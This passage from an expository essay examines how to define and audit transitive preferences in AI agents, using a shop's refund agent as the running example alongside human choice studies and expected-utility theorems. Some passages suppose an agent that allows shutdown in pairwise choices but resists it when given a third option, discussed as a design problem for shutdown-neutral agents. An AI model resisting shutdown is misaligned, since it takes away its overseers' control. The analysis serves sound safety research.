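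| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no | no | yes | vacuously |

The last two rows show that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the mixture model implies the other. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) reports that, with five options, only 12% of all possible choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and only 5% satisfy the mixture model.

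### The dispute about human choices

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people's choices are transitive, and much of the argument concerns which of these conditions to test.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles. He made a series of five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Participants saw the chance only as the black part of a disc, so the chances of neighboring gambles were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to choose by the prize between neighboring gambles and by the chance of winning between gambles far apart in the series.

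Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, he offered each of them all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by his test. The first participant took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighboring gambles, but preferred the last gamble to the first 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

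Regenwetter and colleagues object that a majority cycle is poor evidence of cyclic preferences, since the adviser produces one without having such preferences. They also object to Tversky's statistics, because the standard distribution for his test is wrong for hypotheses made up of inequalities. When Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985, only one of his violations remained significant.

They tested the mixture model instead. With up to five options, a set of choice rates fits some mixture of rankings if and only if every triple satisfies the bound proved above. Six of Tversky's eight participants had rates outside the limits, but only one of these violations was statistically significant. The first participant's excess, for example, was small. In any mixture, the rates along a cycle of five options add up to at most 4, and this participant's added up to 4.10. With 20 choices per pair,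 a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

The same test found significant violations in four of 107 sets of group data from other studies, about as many as chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles and 20 choices per pair. One student violated the model significantly, in two of the three sets.

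This is good evidence against the claim that Tversky had demonstrated cyclic preferences, but weaker evidence that people have orderly ones. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice also fits the mixture model, because drawing all rankings equally often gives a rate of 1/2 for every pair. In one set of gambles, a student in the replication fit the model perfectly even though, when the researchers looked at one choice per pair at a time, 49 of 200 triples were cyclic, about as many as coin tossing would produce.

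Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, argues that choice rates alone can't show whether a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose a person always ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but mistakenly chooses against this ranking in 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. No mixture of rankings produces the resulting rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Another person might follow a cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the ranking X, Y, Z otherwise. For each pair, this person chooses in line with the ranking at a rate of 2/3, which satisfies both the mixture model and weak stochastic transitivity, even though their preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

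Birnbaum therefore repeated the choices and looked at whole patterns of them. He used four triples of gambles from *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Pogrebna and Butler, 2018). In one triple, X has equally likely prizes of $15, $15 and $3, Y pays $10 for certain, and Z has equally likely prizes of $27, $5 and $5. If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

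Each participant faced every choice twice in each of 30 short sessions, 60 times in all. Birnbaum assumed that true preferences stay fixed within a session, so a reversal between the two presentations must be a slip. If the chance of a slip is e, reversals occur with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18%, for example, implies slips on 10% of choices. Having estimated the slip rates, he could also estimate how often each of the six rankings and two cycles was the person's true pattern, and test whether leaving out the cycles made the fit significantly worse.

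It did for 7 of the 22 participants whose data he analyzed. One of them followed the likelier-winner cycle an estimated 95% of the time. Another settled into the same cycle for the last eight sessions, but that person's overall rates still fit a mixture of rankings. For 20 of the 22, however, the most common pattern was a ranking.

Birnbaum has the better evidence on whether some people sometimes have cyclic preferences, since neither slips nor changing rankings plausibly explain eight sessions of the same cycle. We can't infer from his results how common such preferences are, because he chose gambles that had produced cycles before.

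Adopting Thornley's definition avoids much of this dispute for artificial agents. The psychologists want to know which preferences underlie the choices, whereas Thornley defines preferences by the choice probabilities. At a threshold of 0.95, the adviser lacks all three preferences. The hidden pattern still matters to a designer who wants to predict how an agent will make several choices in a row.

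That pattern is hard to observe in a language model. Song and colleagues gave their models each choice as a separate trial, with ten random seeds, so no earlier answer could influence a later one, which one can't assume of people. But separate trials show only how often a model makes each choice. An auditor who asks all the questions in one conversation can see patterns across the answers, but the model can then read its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them.

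### Sample sizes and noise

Suppose an auditor offers the shop's agent a refund or a lamp 60 times, and it refunds every time. An agent that refunds only 95% of the time would do this with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So the auditor can be roughly 95% confident that the agent makes an exception at most about 5% of the time. To lower that bound to 1%, the auditor needs about 300 samples without an exception, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, n samples without an exception give a bound of 3/n.

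Allowing no exceptions also rejects many real preferences. An agent that refunds 99% of the time gets through 60 samples without an exception only 55% of the time. A fairer test takes 200 samples and allows up to four exceptions. The same agent passes this test about 95% of the time, while an agent that refunds 95% of the time passes less than 3% of the time. But ten options form 45 pairs, so testing every pair takes 9,000 samples instead of 2,700.

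An audit can use fewer queries by asking about each pair once and counting cyclic triples, but the count is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose an agent ranks X above Y above Z and errs on each choice independently with probability 0.05. It produces a cycle in one direction if it errs only on X and Z (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05), and in the other direction if it errs on X and Y and on Y and Z but not on X and Z (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95). The total is 4.75%, so a cycle rate of 5% is consistent with a transitive ranking and a little noise. An agent that tosses a coin for each choice still produces cycles in only 25% of triples.

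The baseline rate of cycles depends on the kind of noise. The Bradley–Terry agent described above also errs on 5% of choices between neighbors, but it shows cycles in only about 0.5% of triples because it almost never errs between X and Z. The adviser shows cycles in a third of triples if each question comes on a randomly chosen teaching day, which is more than coin tossing would produce. If all three questions come on the same day, she shows none. Repeating the questions quickly removes independent errors. If the auditor asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the agent that errs on 5% of all choices shows cycles in only about 0.12% of triples. For the adviser, repetition on random days makes cycles more frequent instead.

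Auditors also need to avoid treating a lack of evidence against transitivity as evidence for it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests start from the hypothesis that choices are transitive. An auditor with too little data will rarely reject that hypothesis, even when it is false. Toyoda's test starts from the opposite hypothesis, so a rejection supports transitivity. In simulations with 3 to 15 options and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, it wrongly classified choices as transitive about 5% of the time in the hardest case, as intended. It correctly identified transitive choices more often when there were more comparisons and when choice rates were further from 1/2. The test covers only the weak condition, and Toyoda leaves the strong one to future work.

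### Temperature zero

If the temperature is lowered to 0, one sample per pair is enough, apart from the small variations that server traffic causes. But a choice that the model makes 51% of the time at temperature 1 then looks the same as one that it makes 99% of the time, because at temperature 0 the model makes both every time.

Temperature 0 also removes stochastic choice, the behavioral sign of a lack of preference. The sweetening test then can't be used, because it starts with a pair of options between which the agent chooses stochastically. The agent will appear to have a preference between every pair of options and no preferential gaps. If its answer is a single token, Behavioral Transitivity at temperature 0 is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity at temperature 1, except when options are exactly tied.

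Intermediate temperatures can remove violations or create them. At temperature T, the odds between two single-token answers are the original odds raised to the power 1/T. An agent with rates of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 at temperature 1 violates the condition at a threshold of 0.95. At temperature 0.5 its rates become 0.997, 0.997 and 0.988, and it passes. An agent with the adviser's rates has odds of 2 to 1 on each step of its cycle, so at temperature 1 it passes vacuously because no rate reaches the threshold. At temperature 0.2 the odds become 32 to 1, so every rate in the cycle is 0.97 and the agent violates the condition. When a model reasons at length before answering, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and this formula no longer predicts the final choice.

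At temperature 0, a model that gives one of two options a probability of 0.51 chooses it every time, though an auditor who can read the model's token probabilities can still see the 0.51. On Thornley's definition, the agent prefers that option as long as it runs at temperature 0. A designer who wants an agent to lack particular preferences therefore has to run it at a positive temperature or give it some other source of randomness.

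## When two options count as the same

Behavioral Transitivity compares choices from different pairs, so applying it means treating store credit offered alongside a lamp as the same option as store credit offered alongside a refund. These may be different options, because a customer who gets credit when the shop has a new lamp in stock may be angrier than one who gets it when the lamps have sold out. The agent may therefore be choosing among more options than just a lamp, a refund and store credit.

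Suppose the shop's agent chooses a refund over a lamp, a lamp over credit, and credit over a refund. Now describe each remedy partly by what the agent could have given instead. The three remedies become six options, and the agent's choices are:

- a refund when a lamp was available, over a lamp when a refund was available
- a lamp when credit was available, over credit when a lamp was available
- credit when a refund was available, over a refund when credit was available

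The cycle has disappeared because no option appears in more than one choice. The agent never chooses X over Y and Y over Z, so Behavioral Transitivity never applies. The six options form 15 pairs, but only three of them can be offered. For example, "a refund when a lamp was available" can only be offered alongside a lamp. The same redescription works for any pattern of pairwise choices.

Philosophers call this *reindividuating* the outcomes, and some use it to defend transitivity against apparent counterexamples. Filipović criticizes such defenses in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. The worry is that transitivity would no longer rule anything out, because any apparent violation could be explained away by reindividuating the outcomes.

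### The triviality argument

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applies a similar idea to expected utility. Some people argue that advanced AI systems will choose coherently and therefore pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs Shah's objection from two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. Together, these imply that an agent can maximize a utility function without pursuing a goal.

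A short construction proves the first premise:

1. Let an outcome be the agent's whole history, meaning everything it observes and does.
2. Take any policy. Give utility 1 to every history in which each action is one that the policy might take at that point, and utility 0 to every other history.
3. An agent that follows the policy always ends up with a history of utility 1. No other policy has a higher expected utility, because no history has a utility above 1.
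4. So the agent maximizes expected utility, whatever its policy is.

The shop's agent therefore maximizes expected utility as it goes round its cycle. A program that ignores every complaint and hands out refunds, lamps and credit in rotation also maximizes expected utility, which illustrates the second premise.

The mathematics is correct, but the utility function only restates the policy. Writing it down requires already knowing what the agent does in every situation, so it predicts nothing. Transitivity is useful when choices share options, because nine preferences among ten options can then determine the agent's choices on all 45 pairs. If the options in each choice appear in no other choice, transitivity can't be used to infer one preference from others.

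Step 1 is the weak point. If an outcome is just the remedy the customer receives, no utility function can represent the cycle, because it would have to assign the refund a higher number than the lamp, the lamp a higher number than credit, and credit a higher number than the refund.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not on preferences we could construct to fit its behavior. This is a good reply if preferences exist separately from choices, since we might then discover that the agent doesn't care what else was available. The reply is much less helpful if we follow Thornley in defining a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another, because we then have to know what the options are before we can find the preferences.

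The problem can also arise in Thornley's framework, where the options are ultimately *trajectories*, sequences of states and actions that last until shutdown. If the state records which remedies are on offer, a trajectory that starts with a choice between a refund and a lamp must differ from one that starts with a choice between a refund and credit. Thornley avoids this in the worked examples by describing a trajectory only by when shutdown comes and how many paperclips or dollars the agent produces at each timestep.

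### Broome's reply

The philosopher John Broome thinks that rationality limits how finely we may divide outcomes. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who chooses staying home over a trip to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home. Maurice denies that his preferences are circular. He says that staying home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If these count as two different options, his preferences contain no cycle, and he ranks the options from best to worst as home (instead of Rome), Rome, mountaineering, and home (instead of mountaineering).

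Broome offers two ways to stop everyone from escaping like this. His *principle of individuation* treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His *requirement of indifference* lets Maurice divide outcomes as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between two outcomes if nothing about them justifies a preference. Both have much the same result if fear of looking cowardly doesn't justify a preference. Under the first, there is only one option of staying home, and Maurice's choices form a cycle. Under the second, there can be two, but he must be indifferent between them, while transitivity would require him to prefer the one at the top of his ranking to the one at the bottom.

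Broome's 1993 essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* distinguishes two kinds of followers of Hume. Extreme Humeans think that no preferences are irrational, while moderate Humeans think that no single preference is irrational but some patterns of preferences are. Broome argues that the moderate position is untenable, because transitivity cannot rule anything out unless some single preferences are irrational, such as a preference between two ways of staying home.

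James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by asking Maurice whether he would rather stay home when the alternative was Rome than go mountaineering. If so, Maurice does care about the alternative, and his choices are rational. Mamou objects that this question misses other people with equally good excuses. Mauricette makes the same three choices, but she stays home rather than go to Rome because Italy makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed home. Her excuse concerns a different pair, so Dreier would have to ask about every such pair.

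Dreier's question has a more basic flaw when applied to a trained agent. Nobody can offer the agent a choice between "home when the alternative was Rome" and mountaineering, so no choice could reveal the preference. An auditor could ask a language model the question in words, but its answer would only be a statement about a choice it could never face.

Broome's own proposal does give transitivity content, but it makes transitivity harder for engineers to check. An auditor checking the shop's agent was supposed to need only a record of its choices. On Broome's view, the auditor must also judge whether a customer's anger about the lamp in stock justifies treating credit as two options. Such judgments depend on complicated human values, and Thornley chose a simple condition to avoid those.

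Thornley's 2024 theorem nonetheless contains an assumption much like Broome's requirement of indifference. The theorem concerns states in which an agent can press its shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. As Thorstad explains, Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did in those states. An agent that disliked tampering with the button in itself would violate this assumption, and Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem involve rejecting the assumption.

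### Stipulating the options

Engineers can reply more bluntly that designers can decide what the options are. The shop treats every refund as the same option, whatever else was on offer, and trains and audits the agent accordingly. Mamou argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision captures everything relevant to the agent, and gives no criterion for whether a description is legitimate. If that is right, a designer who stipulates the options doesn't break any rule of the theory.

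A bad stipulation can still make an agent worse at its job. If customers are angrier about credit when a lamp was in stock, an agent that takes this into account may choose in a cycle because doing so serves them well. Training it to be transitive over "refund", "lamp" and "credit" would then make it serve them worse.

Suppose the shop has ten remedies, and therefore 120 triples to check, and it adds an exception that treats "credit when a lamp was available" as a different option from credit in all other choices. An auditor can no longer test the eight triples that contain both credit and a lamp, but the other 112 are unaffected. If the shop treats every remedy as a different option whenever the alternative changes, no testable triples remain. A designer can therefore make a few exceptions, as long as she names them before seeing the agent's choices, because exceptions added after an audit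 could be used to explain away any cycle it found.

When building agents, it seems more useful for the designer to stipulate which options count as the same, using Broome's principle to decide which exceptions are worth making. But this only determines what counts as a violation of transitivity. The network still receives the whole prompt, including the other option on offer, so it may treat two refunds differently even when the designer has decided they are the same.

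### Larger menus

Behavioral Transitivity covers only choices between two options, and agents often choose among more. Thornley's 2024 theorem assumed *menu-independence*, which means that if an agent weakly prefers X to Y when choosing from one menu, it does so for every menu that contains both. His later paper defines preference by pairwise choice and adds a condition called *Maximality*. Under this condition, the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available option, and it chooses stochastically among all the remaining options.

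If the shop's agent has cyclic preferences over the three remedies and all three are on offer, maximality rules out every one of them. When preferences are transitive, at least one option in any finite menu satisfies maximality.

Maximality also implies *contraction consistency*, the condition that if the agent might choose an option from a menu, it might still choose that option when other options are removed. For example, if the agent might choose a lamp from a menu of five remedies, it doesn't prefer any of the other four to the lamp, so removing some of them can't rule the lamp out.

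Amartya Sen's example of polite guests shows how a person's preference for an option can depend on what else is on the menu. In the version that Mamou discusses, a host lets a guest choose between two pieces of fruit and keeps the one that is left. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple but, out of politeness, takes a small apple over a big one. These pairwise choices form a cycle, so they violate Behavioral Transitivity unless we count "the big apple when it leaves my host the small one" as a separate option.

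Another of Sen's guests wants as much cake as possible but will not take the largest slice. This guest therefore takes the smaller of any two slices. These pairwise choices are transitive: small over medium, medium over large, and small over large. But when all three slices are available, the guest takes the medium one. This violates contraction consistency, because the guest wouldn't take the medium slice if only the small and medium ones were there. It also violates Maximality, which would require the small slice.

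Menu effects that appear only with three or more options do not violate pairwise transitivity. An agent could even choose its lowest-ranked option from every menu of three and still satisfy Behavioral Transitivity. This is a serious problem for shutdown, because an agent that always allows shutdown when its only alternative is to resist might resist once it has a third option. Maximality rules this out, but designers may not be able to assume that agents satisfy it. *Rational choice*, which also defines preference by pairwise choice, argues that rationality does not require contraction consistency.

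Language models show a milder version of the effect. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others, and measured how much the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed, on a scale where 1 means no change. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Yet the same models' pairwise choices were mostly transitive.

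### Wording, labels and position

Even to present two options, an auditor has to pick their order, labels and wording, and any of these can change a language model's choice.

An agent that always takes whichever remedy comes first in the prompt will choose in a cycle if the auditor asks "refund or lamp?", "lamp or credit?" and "credit or refund?". If the auditor always lists remedies alphabetically, the same agent's choices rank credit first, a lamp second and a refund last. If the auditor asks each question in both orders and averages the answers, the agent shows no preferences, and it passes only because it has none that could form a cycle.

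In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to pick one of four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, listed in changing orders. Grok 3 chose the first label on the list all 50 times. A version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared on the list.

They also measured how often such changes alter answers to 60 reasoning questions, using 41 model versions. Each model answered every question in its original form, with new labels, with the options reordered, and then in its original form again. The exact repeat was the control, because a model's answers vary somewhat anyway. Among 18 versions run at a requested temperature of 0, reordering changed answers 8.15 percentage points more often than repetition did, and relabeling 6.71 points more often. For ten other versions at the same setting, the differences were 16.57 and 11.80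 points. For 13 versions whose requests didn't specify a temperature, they were 0.56 and 0.70 points, and the reordering difference could easily be due to chance. Since the three groups contain different models, the comparison doesn't show whether temperature explains the gap.

Accuracy can stay the same despite these changes. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly before relabeling and 39 after, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right.

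These questions had correct answers, but when a choice is a matter of preference, position seems to matter most if the options are close. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models pairs of identical portfolios labeled A and B, and nine chose their favored label more than 95% of the time on average. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve favored it on average across both orders.

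An experimenter can average over such effects or count them as failures. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) takes the first approach, showing each pair in both orders, with several wordings and random labels. Buchanan and Foster also average, but they use the logarithms of the odds instead of the rates, which can change the result. Suppose an agent chooses a refund over a lamp 99% of the time when the refund comes first and 89% of the time when it comes second. The average rate is 94%, which is below a 95% threshold. Averaging the log odds gives about 96.6%, which is above it.

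Averaging over wordings can also create violations of transitivity. If an agent's ranking depends on the wording, its averaged choices look like those of an agent that draws a new ranking for every choice. The agent can then fail a transitivity test at a threshold of 0.95 even though its preferences are transitive under every wording.

The stricter approach is to count a preference only if the agent has it under every wording. This never creates a violation of that kind. If the agent is transitive under each wording, and chooses X over Y and Y over Z under all of them, then it also chooses X over Z under all of them. But this approach can leave an agent with few preferences, because a single odd wording is enough to cancel one.

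The better choice depends on who controls the presentation once the agent is in use. If the shop's software shuffles the remedies before every decision, the shuffling is part of the system, and the average over orders describes how the system behaves. If customers or sellers can choose the order or wording, they can steer the agent, and the average doesn't show how easily they can do so.

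## From transitive preferences to expected utility

If the shop's agent satisfies Behavioral Transitivity over finitely many options, we can give each option a score so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher score. For example, we can score each option by the number of options it beats. If the agent prefers a refund to a lamp, transitivity implies that the refund beats everything the lamp beats. It also beats the lamp, so its score is at least one higher than the lamp's.

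But a higher score does not imply a preference. Suppose the agent always takes a refund over a lamp and tosses a coin between credit and either of them. The refund scores 1, and the lamp and credit score 0. The refund outscores both, but the agent prefers it only to the lamp and has a gap between it and credit. The gap can't be distinguished from the preference using the scores alone. Having one-way scores is also a weak condition, because every acyclic agent has them, including those that violate Behavioral Transitivity.

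This agent prefers one remedy to another if and only if the first is higher in both of two rankings, "refund, lamp, credit" and "credit, refund, lamp". Every agent that satisfies Behavioral Transitivity over finitely many options can be described by a set of rankings in this way. Conversely, every agent described this way is transitive, because if all the rankings put X above Y and Y above Z, they all put X above Z. A transitive agent therefore chooses X over Y reliably when all its rankings put X above Y, and chooses at random when they disagree.

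### Completeness and a single ranking

If the agent's transitive preferences are also complete, they have no gaps, and a single ranking with ties can represent them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, a utility function can exactly represent preferences over a finite set of options if and only if they are complete and transitive.

The numbers in such a function only give the order of the outcomes, so they can't guide choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but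 leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

With infinitely many options, even complete and transitive preferences may not be representable by a utility function. Suppose an agent can refund any amount of money, not just whole cents, at any moment of the day. It always prefers the larger refund, and it prefers the earlier of two equal refunds. A utility function would have to give each amount its own interval of utilities, from the utility of refunding it at midnight up to the utility of refunding it immediately, and these intervals couldn't overlap. Every interval contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each amount would need a different fraction. But there are more possible amounts of money than fractions, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

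In the 1950s the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a continuity condition removes this problem for ordinary spaces of options, such as amounts of money and times. The condition is that if each option in a sequence is at least as good as Y, and the sequence converges to X, then X is at least as good as Y, and likewise for "at most as good". The refund agent violates this condition. It prefers $40.01 at midnight to $40 at once, and likewise for $40.001, $40.0001 and so on, but the sequence converges to $40 at midnight, which it likes less than $40 at once.

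Real software rounds money to cents and time to fractions of a second, so it has finitely many remedies and the problem does not arise. The problem matters more for lotteries, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated four axioms for preferences over lotteries. A *mixture* of two lotteries gives the agent one of them with some probability and the other with the remaining probability.

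- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one of them to the other.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent weakly prefers L to M and M to N, it weakly prefers L to N.
- *Continuity*: if the agent weakly prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: the agent weakly prefers L to M if and only if it weakly prefers a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N in the same proportion.

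They proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a utility so that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. It is easy to show that an agent with such utilities satisfies the axioms, because expected utilities are numbers and a mixture's expected utility is the weighted average of the expected utilities of the lotteries in it. The proof of the converse constructs the utilities from the agent's preferences.

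The shop's agent illustrates how the construction works. There are four possible outcomes: a new lamp arrives, the customer gets a refund, the customer gets credit, or the lamp goes missing. The agent can send a lamp with a courier who delivers 70% of parcels, or pass the complaint to a supervisor, who gives a refund half the time and credit the other half. The steps below follow the proof for finitely many outcomes in *Choice under Uncertainty* (Levin, 2006).

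1. Find the best and worst outcomes. Completeness and transitivity put the four outcomes in a ranking. Suppose the lamp arriving is best and the lamp going missing is worst. This step uses transitivity, because a cycle might have no best outcome. Write G(p) for the gamble in which the lamp arrives with probability p and otherwise goes missing.
2. Show that a higher chance of the best outcome is better. G(0.8) and G(0.7) agree on a 0.7 chance of arrival and a 0.2 chance of loss. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, where the lamp arrives under G(0.8) and goes missing under G(0.7). By independence, the agent prefers G(0.8). This step doesn't use transitivity.
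3. Find an equally good gamble for each outcome. By continuity, some G(p) is exactly as good as a refund. Suppose it is G(0.8), and that G(0.5) is exactly as good as credit. Transitivity ensures that each outcome has only one such p. If a refund were as good as both G(0.8) and G(0.7), those two gambles would be equally good, which contradicts step 2.
4. Substitute the gambles for the outcomes. By independence, passing the complaint to the supervisor stays equally good if G(0.8) replaces the refund, and again if G(0.5) replaces the credit. Transitivity connects the original lottery to the one after both replacements.
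5. Reduce the result to a single gamble. The supervisor's decision is now a coin toss between G(0.8) and G(0.5), so the lamp arrives with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. This is G(0.65), because the theory describes a lottery only by the final probabilities of its outcomes. This step doesn't use transitivity.
6. Compare. Sending the lamp is G(0.7), which the agent prefers to G(0.65) by step 2. The supervisor's decision is as good as G(0.65), so by transitivity the agent prefers to send the lamp.

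The 0.65 in step 5 is the expected utility of passing the complaint on, if an arriving lamp has utility 1, a refund 0.8, credit 0.5 and a missing lamp 0. The same steps turn any lottery over these outcomes into G(p), where p is the lottery's expected utility. Multiplying the four utilities by ten gives the 10, 8, 5 and 0 that the shop's agent had at the start.

Under Thornley's definitions, Behavioral Transitivity implies the transitivity axiom, but the other axioms require more. In step 3, the agent must choose at random between a refund and a lamp with a 0.8 chance of arriving, and must always choose the lamp if the chance is even slightly higher. A language model whose choice rates shift gradually as an offer improves has preferential gaps instead, so it violates completeness even if its preferences are transitive.

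### Which features of the utilities are meaningful

The choice of 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes was arbitrary. If utilities u represent an agent's preferences over lotteries, so do a × u + b for any positive a and any b. Levin proves that no other utilities represent the same preferences in this way. For the shop's agent, 25, 21, 15 and 5 would represent the same preferences as 10, 8, 5 and 0.

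Changing the zero or unit of an agent's utility scale doesn't change the ratios between differences in utility. For example, the difference between credit and a refund is always three fifths of the difference between a missing lamp and credit. But a utility of 8 for one agent and 4 for another doesn't show that the first agent cares more, because each agent's zero and unit are arbitrary.

Other changes of scale keep the ranking of outcomes but alter the ranking of lotteries. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* gives the square root as an example. Taking square roots of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 gives about 1, 0.89, 0.71 and 0. Passing the complaint to the supervisor then has an expected utility of about 0.80, more than the 0.70 for sending the lamp, so the agent's choice reverses.

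### Ranking lotteries by their median

An agent can have complete and transitive preferences over lotteries without maximizing expected utility. Suppose the shop's agent also sells returned lamps and ranks sales by their median payoff, the smallest amount for which the sale has at least a 50% chance of bringing in that much or less. Every sale has a median, and medians are numbers, so the ranking is complete and transitive.

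The agent can sell one lot at auction, with a 0.6 chance of $100 and a 0.4 chance of nothing, or to a dealer for $50. The medians are $100 and $50, so it chooses the auction. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the bank blocks the payment, whichever sale the agent chooses. The auction now brings $100 with probability 0.48 and nothing with probability 0.52, so its median is $0. The dealer pays $50 with probability 0.8, so its median is still $50, and the agent switches to the dealer.

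This violates independence, because the second choice differs from the first only in mixing both sales with the same chance of getting nothing. No utility function fits both choices. If nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires 0.6 × u($100) to be more than u($50). The second requires 0.48 × u($100) to be less than 0.8 × u($50). Dividing both sides by 0.8 makes 0.6 × u($100) less than u($50), which contradicts the first requirement.

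The median rule also violates continuity, because no mixture of $100 and $0 has a median of $50. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides give an example that violates only independence. A diner prefers whichever lottery has a probability of steak closer to 1/2, so the diner prefers an even chance of steak to no chance. If we mix each lottery equally with a guaranteed steak, the chances become 3/4 and 1/2, and the diner now prefers the second.

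The slides suggest reading independence as consistency over time. If the agent commits to the dealer before it knows whether the bank will block the payment, and then learns that the payment will go through, it will wish it had chosen the auction. Transitivity doesn't prevent this, because it constrains the agent's choices between options but doesn't cover how those options change as the agent learns more.

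### Without continuity

Continuity is a substantive constraint on preferences, though it looks like the most technical axiom. In Levin's example, it implies that for some small enough chance of being killed, a gamble between $10 and being killed is exactly as good as getting nothing. Someone who refused to accept any extra chance of death for money would violate it.

Without continuity, utilities can be lists of numbers. The agent compares two lists by their first numbers, moving to the next number only when there is a tie. This ranking is still complete and transitive. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recommends such utilities so that obeying a shutdown instruction takes priority over any amount of success at a task.

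The drawback is that the second number may hardly ever matter. If refunding leaves a 0.999999 chance that the agent will obey a later shutdown instruction, and sending a lamp leaves a 0.999998 chance, the agent will refund the customer no matter how much the customer wants a lamp. A designer could make the agent treat nearly equal chances as ties. But then, like Luce's coffee drinker, the agent would be indifferent between neighboring chances but not between distant ones, and this could bring back violations of transitivity.

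### Without completeness

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of the theory holds without completeness. Under suitable versions of the other conditions, there is still a utility function that gives a lottery higher expected utility than any lottery it is preferred to, but a lottery with higher expected utility is no longer necessarily preferred. This is the lottery version of the one-way scores at the start of this section.

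An exact description again needs several functions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found the conditions under which one exists in 2004, as *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) recounts. If preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a continuity condition, a set of utility functions describes them exactly. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if and only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

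For example, suppose the shop's agent has two utility functions. Both assign 10 to an arriving lamp and 0 to a missing lamp, but one assigns 8 to a refund and the other assigns 5. If the chance of arrival is above 0.8, the lamp has the higher expected utility on both functions, and if it is below 0.5, the refund does. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the two functions rank the options differently, so the agent has no preference. Raising the chance from 0.60 to 0.61 increases the lamp's expected utility on both functions, but the agent still lacks a preference, so this is a preferential gap in Thornley's sense.

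The set of functions doesn't determine what the agent does inside the gap. It could toss a coin, refund 90% of the time, or follow one of its two functions. If it followed one function, there would be no gap on a behavioral definition. So a designer who wants gaps also needs a condition that makes the agent choose stochastically when its functions disagree.

Continuity also needs care, because strong versions of it can force preferences to be complete. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) shows that if no two different options are equally good and preferences satisfy two continuity conditions, the options must lie on a single line and the agent must rank them all in order along it. The example above shows how gaps conflict with such conditions. At a chance of exactly 0.8, one function gives a tie and the other ranks the lamp higher. If that counts as a preference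 for the lamp, an arbitrarily small reduction in the chance destroys the preference. If it doesn't, the agent prefers the lamp at every chance just above 0.8 but not at 0.8 itself. No experiment could distinguish these two cases, but a theorem that assumes both kinds of continuity won't apply to this agent.

### Without transitivity

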